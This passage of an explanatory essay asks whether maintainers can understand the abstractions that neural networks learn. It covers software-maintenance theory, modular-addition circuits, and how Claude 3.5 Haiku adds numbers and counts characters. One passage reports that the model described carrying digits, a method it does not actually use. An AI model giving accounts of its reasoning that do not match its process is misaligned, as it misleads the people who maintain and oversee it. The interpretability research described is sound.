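# Whether the abstractions learned by neural models can be made interpretable to human maintainers

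## What does a maintainer need to know about a system?

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can use, what a trained neural network computes and how. Neural networks run inside chatbots, coding tools, vehicles and many other systems, and someone has to find out why a network goes wrong, correct it, and adapt it when requirements change. In software, that person is a maintainer, and maintainers rely heavily on abstractions. An abstraction is a simplified unit, such as a concept or a procedure, that stands for many details and that people can use without attending to those details. Programmers choose and name the abstractions in a program, and sometimes document their purpose. Training also produces intermediate concepts and procedures inside a neural network, but nobody chose, named or documented them. How far people can make these learned abstractions intelligible to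 a maintainer is an open question, and the answer depends on what maintainers need to know, which has been studied most for ordinary programs.

### Using code without reading it

A programmer who calls `sorted(prices)` in Python gets back the same prices in ascending order. There are many ways to sort a list, but the programmer can use the function without knowing which one Python uses. It is enough to know the interface, the stated way in which other parts of a program may use the function. Here, the caller passes in a list of comparable items and gets back a new list in order. Python's developers changed part of the sorting method in version 3.11, and programs that called the function kept working without edits.

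The caller sometimes needs to know things that the short description left out, as when the list is too big for the computer's memory or the program depends on equal items keeping their original order. Programmers call this a leak. Anyone who repairs the sort itself has to read its code.

*On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas 1971; journal version 1972) proposes starting from the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each its own module (a separately written part) that hides it from the others. Programmers call this information hiding. The paper's example is a small indexing program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. If one module handles storage and the others call its functions whenever they need a character,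 changing the storage format means editing only that module. The more obvious division follows the order of processing, with one module each for input, rotation, sorting and output. Every module then depends on how the lines are stored in memory, so changing the format means rewriting most of the program.

For a maintainer, the value of such a boundary is that it limits how much one has to read before making a change.

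### The part that is not in the text

Maintainers constantly use knowledge that good boundaries don't capture. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, borrowing the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. A person has a theory of an activity if they can carry it out and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

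Much of the argument rested on two cases. In one, a group had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated program text and extensive design notes, and could ask the first group for advice. Even so, in several of their main proposals they ignored facilities that were discussed at length in the documentation, and added patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure. The first group spotted this instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that guidance. After about ten years the old structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

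The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since its design, and they relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated program text. They could not think of any other documentation that would be useful. Groups at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the original programmers solved easily.

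Naur listed three things that such programmers know beyond the documents. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and why each part is the way it is. When a new demand arrives, they can also see which of the program's existing functions it resembles, and so where the change belongs. Naur held that no set of rules captures this sense of similarity. On his view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results, and reviving it from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

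That last claim looks too strong, or at least untested. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) reports a survey of developers on GitHub. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble. Developers of 24 systems, 39% of those who answered, agreed that losing the main authors would do serious damage. Of the 27 who disagreed, 21 said that others could take over, and two projects had already survived such a loss. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) counts a project as surviving if new main developers take over after all the old ones have left. Such survival doesn't contradict Naur, though, because the newcomers may have learned from the people they replaced.

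AI coding tools have reopened the dispute. Storey (2026), a software engineering researcher, describes a student team that by the seventh or eighth week of a course could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey thinks the larger problem was that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) disagrees with Naur, arguing that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be recorded outside minds, chiefly in code, where people can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for well-written prose. These positions rest on argument and anecdote, and nobody seems to have run an experiment that would decide between them.

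All of them assume that somebody once had the theory. For a trained network, nobody did, because its developers understand the training procedure but not the procedures that training produced. A maintainer who wants a theory of those procedures has to build it from the finished network, which Naur advised against. But anyone who has the network can run and alter it as often as they like.

### How much developers understand

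Maintainers never fully understand ordinary software, so it would be unfair to demand that they fully understand a neural network. For *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, managers, architects and entrepreneurs, then asked 56 professionals, including 8 of the interviewees, to rate statements from −3 (strong disagreement) to 3 (strong agreement).

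Levy and Feitelson's interviewees distinguished several depths of understanding. People can use a component with only a black-box understanding of what it does, but to change it they need a white-box understanding of how it works. Levy and Feitelson add an "out-of-the-box" level, about how code interacts with its surroundings, which matters mostly for optimisation, and an "unboxable" level, for the assumptions and reasons behind a design that nobody can recover from the code. This last level is close to Naur's theory, and it is lost in the way Naur described. One interviewee spoke of parts of a system where people can still fix bugs although nobody understands the philosophy of the module any more.

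The interviews also showed that developers avoid having to understand code where they can, because understanding it is hard work and the code will soon change anyway. They trust a popular library because many others have looked at it. They change code they only half understand and run the tests to see whether anything broke, which one interviewee called an "automation of understanding". Interviewees most often estimated that about 20% of the people on a team understand the whole system well. Levy and Feitelson list among their insights that nobody can fully understand a large-scale system.

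Survey respondents rated good names highest among the aids to understanding, with an average of 2.59, ahead of usage examples at 2.43 and design documents at 1.41. They also tended to agree that they do not always trust documentation (0.74). The general picture would surprise few programmers, but the evidence has weaknesses. The interviewees came from a handful of companies in one country, the survey statements mostly restated the interview findings, and the 20% is an estimate by colleagues that no comprehension test has confirmed.

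So the fair standard for a model is that maintainers understand the parts they work on, as deeply as the work requires. This may be harder with a model than with ordinary code. Nobody grasps a million lines of code at once, but a competent person can usually understand any single function completely. One interviewee remarked that with a deep learning system one could follow the whole architecture, every layer and data transfer, "and still I will not have a clue what my code does".

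### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. With inputs 1 and 3 and weights 2 and −0.5, the sum is 0.5 and so is the output. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −1 and the output would be 0. A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side, and its outputs feed the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, but the outputs, called activations, vary with the input.

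A training algorithm sets a language model's weights, rather than a person setting them by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random weights and have the model predict the next word of a text trillions of times. After each attempt, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model for a narrower purpose.

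Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text, the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simplified equation for what one layer does to it, which in shorter notation comes to:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + a + m$$

Here $r$ is the list at one position before the layer, and $r_{\text{new}}$ is the list at the same position after it. Several units called attention heads together compute the attention term $a$, which brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term $m$ comes from a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. The layer adds both terms to $r$, so every layer reads from and writes to the same list. The equation does not show that in most real models, the MLP reads the list after attention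 has added to it.

Anyone with the model's files can print all of these numbers, but they don't explain the model, and a person can't predict its next answer by reading them. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input or the coming output that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French. If the residual stream holds $d$ numbers, each activation $r$ is a point in $d$-dimensional space. A feature often corresponds to a direction $v$ in that space, and the dot product $r \cdot v$ measures how strongly the feature is present.

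*From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes components from features. Components, such as neurons and attention heads, are built into the model and carry out its computation. Features are hypotheses about which variables the model uses. They need not match components one-to-one, and one neuron can take part in several features, perhaps because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. A well-known example involves induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, so that a second "Mrs" leads to the same surname as the first.

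Researchers test such hypotheses with a few operations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. Ablation means switching off a component, or replacing its output with an average, to see what depends on it. Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations $r$, giving $r + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Patching means recording activations from one input and inserting them while the model processes another.

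*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how interpretability research has moved from asking whether activations encode a property (which a probe can show), to whether a component causes a behaviour (patching), to what algorithm connects input and output (circuit analysis). A successful probe does not show that the model uses that property. Ablation can also mislead, since researchers have seen other components take over the work of one they had switched off.

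### How people maintain networks now

Studies of practice describe maintainers working mostly from outside the model. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers responsible for machine learning models in products such as chatbots and autonomous vehicles. The engineers retrain on a schedule, release each new model to a growing share of users, and often keep an older one to fall back on. When something goes wrong, they frequently leave the model alone and add a rule to handle its output. One engineer's model kept failing to recognise the name of the Egyptian president, which has many spellings. Relabelling the training data was too much work, so the engineer added a check for similar strings. Another team's customer-service chatbot made up opening hours, so the team now filters out suggested replies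 that mention a time.

Such rules pile up, and one engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved, because nobody could foresee what else would fail. Most of the bugs that Shankar and colleagues heard about were one-offs that were slow to diagnose. Interviewees also complained that when an engineer who had defined the data checks left, colleagues had trouble interpreting them, a problem Naur would have recognised.

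Zohra and Johnson (2025) report in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* that existing tools flag problems but give little help in finding their causes. Their participants resorted to print statements, logs and manual checks of the data. One participant found that a model did badly on names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group, so they collected more such names and retrained it. The study is weak evidence at most, because it included only four interviews, all with academic researchers.

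For some engineers, maintenance only means restoring accuracy. In *Staying Alive* (2025), a network modelled a piece of equipment, and a valve leak in that equipment raised the network's mean squared error to 1.08, compared with about 0.20 on validation data. Fine-tuning all the weights brought the error back to 0.20 in under two seconds, and did not require anyone to know what any weight stood for.

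Teams that build products on someone else's language model often cannot access its weights. Their main control is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. A rough classifier assigned 58% of the words to tools and protocols and about 5% to safety policy. Successive versions replaced thousands of words per release. Most of the prompts are leaks or reconstructions, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that a system prompt is a configuration file that needs constant upkeep. *What Slows Down FMware Development* (2025), a study of problem reports on GitHub, found a gap in the tools for diagnosing and debugging this kind of software.

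A company that trains its own models can also examine and change their training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", which appeared in answers 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Staff later noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". They then compared outputs from training and found that the reward for that personality, a score that training pushes the model to increase, favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same task without them in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training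 by then, so staff added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, a coding tool.

This account describes competent maintenance without probes or circuits. The evidence was text and reward scores, and the cause was in the training procedure. The problem was easier to find because its symptom was a word that anyone could count. A fault in how a model weighs evidence, for example, would have no such countable sign.

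### Five maintenance tasks

Maintainers perform five tasks with ordinary programs and try to perform the same five with models. The tasks are worth distinguishing because a method can work for one and be useless for another.

1. Locate the part responsible for a behaviour. A programmer with a debugger can usually follow a wrong result back to a function. OpenAI found the reward that produced the goblins, which is a cause in training; the part of GPT-5.5 that produced them stayed unidentified.

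2. Describe what that part does, accurately enough that someone who has not examined it can rely on the description. This is the job of a good name or a stated interface.

3. Predict what the part will do on new inputs. "Returns the items in ascending order" covers lists that nobody has tried yet. A label that fits only the examples its author looked at fails here.

4. Change it without side effects. This is a task of its own because a change can work as intended and still do damage elsewhere. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes edits to a model's stored knowledge that barely moved its scores on a persona test, yet left it more willing to endorse harmful actions and prone to political tangents.

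5. Keep the description valid as the system changes. Comments in ordinary code go stale, and one of Levy and Feitelson's interviewees had a rule for them: "respect them and suspect them". With a network the problem may be worse, since a single round of retraining can alter every weight at once.

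## How do learned abstractions differ from those programmers design?

A programmer maintaining code starts from divisions that somebody made on purpose. In clock arithmetic, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The Python expression for this is `(a + b) % p`, which adds two numbers, divides by `p` and keeps the remainder. A programmer would put that line in a named function and document its inputs and output. The calculation is then in one place, and a text search for the function's name finds the code that calls it.

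A neural network can learn the same calculation as a hand-written program, but nobody divides it into named parts with declared interfaces. Training adjusts the weights to improve the answers and usually doesn't reward clean boundaries. Later layers can read anything that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, including quantities that an engineer would have kept private. The signals also vary by degree. A program would store "this text is French" as true or false, while in a network the dot product $r \cdot v$ might be 0.4 for one sentence and 6 for another. A single procedure can be spread over hundreds of neurons, sometimes with backups that take over if one part fails, and a single feature can serve tasks that seem unrelated. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us".

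Some of this is also true of bad software. A program full of global variables, which any function may read or overwrite, has weak boundaries, and a program shipped only as machine code has usually lost its names. But people who repair such programs can assume that somebody had a reason for each part, and can try to guess what it was.

### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers ran into the practical consequences before anyone could trace procedures inside a large network. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, summarized the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts sales from a hundred input signals. If the typical values of one signal shift, or someone adds or removes a signal, retraining may change how much the model relies on all the others. A new training setting or a different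 choice of data can have the same effect.

A module in Parnas's sense can change internally without breaking its neighbours because they depend only on what its interface specifies, whereas a trained model depends on whatever regularities its inputs contained. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that uses a miscalibrated signal from another system. The model probably learned to compensate for the error, so its behaviour changes suddenly when the other team quietly corrects the signal. Ordinary programs sometimes rely on a neighbour's bug too, but training routinely produces such dependence. A stricter interface is hard to write because engineers use machine learning mainly where they can't specify the behaviour they want without data.

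Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, reached a similar view after 14 interviews and a survey with 551 responses at Microsoft. They give two reasons why learned models are hard to separate into modules. First, engineers can't extend a model by attaching another one to it. For example, a language model for English and a separate model for ordering pizza won't work together unless someone trains them together. Second, models in the same product affect one another even when separate teams keep the code apart. Improving one model can make the whole product worse because the rest of the system is still tuned to the old version.

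The pizza example is dated, because a current language model can take a pizza order in English or French without special training. But developers achieved this by training one larger model on many languages and tasks together, and they still have no general way to combine separately trained skills. The model's weights have no interface separating "French" from "pizza."

A learned part can sometimes behave a little like the library functions programmers write, at least in arithmetic and at small scale. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer that adds whole numbers, whose workings the researchers verified in full. They inserted it into a larger untrained network and trained the combination to do both addition and subtraction. The combined network reused much of the addition circuitry for both tasks, which made the subtraction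 easier to verify.

The reports from Google and Microsoft rest on engineers' experience, not measurement, and they concern whole models inside larger products. Whether a single model contains anything like modules is a separate question that requires examining the model's internals.

### Modular addition, step by step

The best-studied case is a network that computes `(a + b) % p`. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. It is tiny by today's standards, with 512 neurons, four attention heads and a little over 200,000 weights. It received each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 is closer to 6 than to 90.

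The trained network places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation, much as the hour hand of a clock does. In a simple example with $p = 7$, each number stands for a multiple of one seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. This is correct because 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

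A network can't add angles directly, because it holds coordinates. For a frequency $k$, which sets how many steps around the circle separate one number from the next, write $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The network's first weights turn $a$ into the pair $\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a)$, and do the same for $b$. The attention heads and neurons then combine the pairs. If $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$ are the two angles, the combination follows two identities from school trigonometry:

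$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta \cos\varphi - \sin\theta \sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta + \varphi) = \sin\theta \cos\varphi + \cos\theta \sin\varphi$$

For 5 and 4 with $k = 1$, the first line comes to (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees.

Finally, the output weights compare this position with that of every candidate answer $c$, using a third identity, $\cos(x - y) = \cos x \cos y + \sin x \sin y$. They add up the results for all the frequencies:

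$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{p}\right)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here exactly when $a + b - c$ is a multiple of $p$. The correct answer therefore gets the highest score. With $p = 7$, $a = 5$, $b = 4$ and the frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | Term for $k = 1$ | Term for $k = 2$ | Score |
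|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the runners-up. With $k = 1$ alone, the runners-up score 0.62 against 1.00 for the right answer. With $p = 113$ and a single frequency, they would score 0.998, and a little noise could make a wrong answer score highest. Waves of different frequencies peak together only at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined mostly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

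The evidence for this account is unusually good. When the team removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its error rose sharply, while removing the others did no harm. Replacing the output scores with the formula, and fitting only the strength of each of the five waves, reduced the error on the test pairs by about 80%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula built on a single frequency, and substituting that formula for all 433 raised the error by only 3%. The remaining 79 neurons fit less well, and the wave formula leaves about 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained.

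Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find repeating patterns in the network's activations, and that five frequencies could account for 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million output scores. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the rotation method, while its results on the test pairs hardly changed. Those results jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". A maintainer who watched only the test scores would have missed the period in which the network was changing its method.

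The one-line program first computes 9 and then reduces it to 2, so a debugger can stop between the two steps. The rotation method never produces the 9. Wrapping round is a property of the circle, and no component corresponds to the `%` sign, so a maintainer looking for the remainder step would not find one. The modulus is also harder to change. A programmer can change 113 to 97 in the program in a second, but in the network 113 is built into the angles in the input and output weights and the number of possible answers, and the practical way to change it is to train again.

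### Other networks, other methods

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on this task don't all learn the same procedure, so a careful analysis of one cannot be assumed to document the others. They named the rotation method the Clock, then trained a nearly identical transformer, with $p = 59$, in which the attention heads could no longer vary how much they drew from each position. It also reached perfect accuracy, but its internal behaviour did not fit the Clock.

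This network uses a method called the Pizza. It puts both numbers on a circle, as the Clock does, and then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs whose sums have the same remainder have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint falls in. A plausible reason for the difference is that the Clock has to multiply coordinates, which variable attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

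The midpoint method has a peculiar weakness. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other and so do 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. In general each wave in the score shrinks by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k (a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{p}\right)$$

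With $p = 7$ and the frequencies 1 and 2 again, the sums 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 all leave a remainder of 2, but the correct answer scores 2.00, 1.52 and 1.12 respectively. The Clock would give 2.00 each time. The formula that Zhong and colleagues worked out predicted where the network would fail. When they reduced the network to a single circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and to zero at particular distances between $a$ and $b$. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network compensated for an imperfect procedure by running several copies of it in parallel, whereas a programmer would more likely have fixed the procedure itself.

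They also found networks that did neither. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others put the numbers along a line or on a looping three-dimensional curve, and the team left the analysis of these networks' methods for later work. The cutoff for "circular" was strict, and the experiment deliberately varied the networks' attention and width, so these shares don't estimate what a typical training run produces. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. It also notes that the circle contradicts a standard theory of how classifiers arrange their answers, which predicts that 113 possible answers will spread out over 112 dimensions.

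Researchers dispute the division into Clock and Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's team had published. They grouped neurons that shared a frequency, rather than studying them one at a time, and looked at the shape each group formed. In both networks the shape was a filled disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces, and hundreds of newly trained networks with the same two designs were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Some difference remains, since the two published networks failed on different inputs when Zhong's team cut them down to one circle. Researchers therefore agree about the circles at the start and the waves at the end of the best-understood algorithm in the field,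 but still disagree about the middle step.

A more abstract description may cover all of these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares what the networks do to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. On this account, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are close together on that group's circle, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of $p$. McCracken and colleagues found that the description fitted transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

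They liken this to a search algorithm that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. A maintainer who only wants to know what the network will answer can use the abstract description and ignore the Clock and the Pizza, but changing the network or explaining why it fails on 2 and 8 requires the details that the description leaves out.

How orderly a learned procedure looks can also depend on the mathematics people use to analyse it. Networks that learned to multiply modulo $p$ seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the analysis. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 5 is $3^5$ and 4 is $3^4$, multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 9, which is equivalent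 to 3 because the powers repeat every six steps. The result is $3^3$, or 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. The network was multiplying in this way, by adding exponents that wrap around. When the researchers analysed it in terms of exponents instead of the numbers themselves, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clean groups.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves and trigonometric identities again in a very different kind of network that learned to add numbers presented as pictures. By then researchers knew what to look for. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay defending funding for mathematics, argues that people could decode the original network only because they recognised Fourier structure (patterns built from waves). The history of the multiplication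 networks supports this, since their regularity was there all along but the usual tools did not reveal it.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so its arithmetic procedures have to share the network with everything else it has learned. Researchers at Anthropic traced which features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, raised or lowered the activity of others as the model computed an answer. To find out what each feature responded to, they had the model add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when the feature was active.

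The model computes 36 + 59 along two paths at the same time. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, which deals only with the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Features at the end combine the two results to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path effectively uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, which schoolchildren also learn. But the school method adds the columns in order and carries a 1, whereas the traced paths run in parallel and have no carrying step.

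When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the features again for this version of the question and found the same two paths. The model probably learned to add by being trained to get sums right, and learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training data. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. Unlike an outdated code comment, which was usually accurate once, the model's explanation had never described its method. A maintainer who accepted it might look for a fault in a carrying step that doesn't exist.

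The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical observations, where the feature was active just before the minute when an observation ended. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one had begun at minute 6, so the model predicted 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds a 9 to a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

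A well-written program also has one adding routine that many other parts call, but a programmer can list the callers. The researchers found these cases by reading texts in which the feature was active, and such a search can't show that every case has been found. They also leave open what triggers the addition in each setting. A maintainer who adjusted the feature to correct an arithmetic mistake could change the dates in a bibliography without thinking to test them.

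Research on open-weight models has produced two competing accounts of how language models do arithmetic. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each follow a simple rule, such as becoming active when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, and together they favour the right answer without following a general algorithm. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue that the three models they studied do follow an algorithm. These models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and add them using a version of the Clock algorithm.

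The heuristic and helix accounts of how models add may overlap. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so it could equally be described as part of a wave. Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit features repeat in this way, while its features for approximate size look more like heuristics about ranges. The choice of description still matters to a maintainer, because correcting one sum may mean finding and changing a few separate rules if the model uses a bag of heuristics, but could disturb many other sums if they depend on the same helix.

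### Counting characters without a counter

Many plain-text files have lines of a fixed width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict where each line will end. A programmer would keep a counter, add the length of each word, and start a new line when the next word no longer fits. A language model can't see the width of the page, and it receives tokens of varying length without being given the number of characters in each. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the line breaks.

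The model represents the number of characters so far on the line as a position along a curve in activation space. Each feature covers a short stretch of the curve, with its activity peaking near a certain count and fading on either side as the next feature becomes active. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, brain cells that become active when an animal is in a particular spot. The model updates its position on the curve by adding up token lengths. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to reveal how much room is left on the line. Later layers arrange the estimates so that a straight boundary separates cases where the line should break from cases where it should not.

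The learned abstraction does the same job as a programmer's counter, and anyone who knew the task could have guessed that the model must track a length and compare it with a limit. Its form is much harder to guess. A program's counter is a single number stored in one place, with an exact value such as 41 or 42. In the model, the count is a position on a bent line that several features share, and neighbouring counts blur into each other. The researchers also found "visual illusions", particular sequences of characters that throw off the model's estimate of its position but that a programmer's counter would treat like any others.

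*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated parts of the study on models with public weights. It found the same kind of features, each most active at a different position in the line, and showed that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks. It also compared these features with their automatically generated labels, which often omitted their role in counting. A maintainer who searched the labels for terms related to position while fixing a line-breaking fault could easily miss the features involved in counting.

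## Do models form the same concepts as people?

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers and predicts line breaks by unfamiliar methods, but it tracks quantities that people also use, such as the last digit of a number or the length of a line. If that is typical, a maintainer can hope to name most of what a model represents. But if models often group things differently from people, a short label will be wrong for some inputs.

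### Information that matters at a distance

A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but an engineer needs only one number, the gear's angle, to predict the rest of the gearbox. Similarly, an engineer can treat a resistor as a fixed relation between voltage and current and ignore its molecules. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, generalised from such cases in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

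The hypothesis combines three claims. First, for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds all the information relevant far away, because noise and chaos wipe out the rest on the way. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth called the hypothesis mainly empirical. He planned to test it by simulating physical systems in detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether people recognise it, but the tools for this did not exist in 2021.

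Part of the theory has arrived since. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's concepts are certain to translate into another's. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about some data but may explain the data with different hidden variables. Split the data into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the molecules in two distant portions of a gas. A hidden variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

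- Mediation: for anyone who knows the variable, neither part holds further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Each portion has the same temperature, and someone who knows it can learn nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in the other.

Now suppose that Alice's variable $A$ is a natural latent and that Bob's variable $B$ satisfies mediation. By redundancy, Alice can compute $A$ from either part:

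$$A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Given $B$, the two parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are also always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of $B$ therefore fixes the value of $A$, so Alice's concept is a function of Bob's. The redundancy condition is also necessary for Alice to be certain of a translation. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his hidden variable, since both trivially satisfy mediation, so $A$ must follow from each part alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds under small errors in the two conditions.

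The theorem is weaker than it may sound to a maintainer. Some data have no natural latent. The theorem also requires identical predictions, which people and language models don't make. And even if it proves that some function maps the model's variables to a person's, that function may be complicated or hard to find. The networks that multiply by adding exponents contained an orderly procedure, but researchers overlooked it until they tried the right change of variables.

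### Do models resemble one another?

If the hypothesis is right, models with different designs and training data should end up with similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this is happening. Two models' activations can't be compared number by number, because the numbers mean different things in each, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods. For each item $i$, they took the $k$ items with the most similar activations in model A, did the same in model B, and counted the overlap:

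$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

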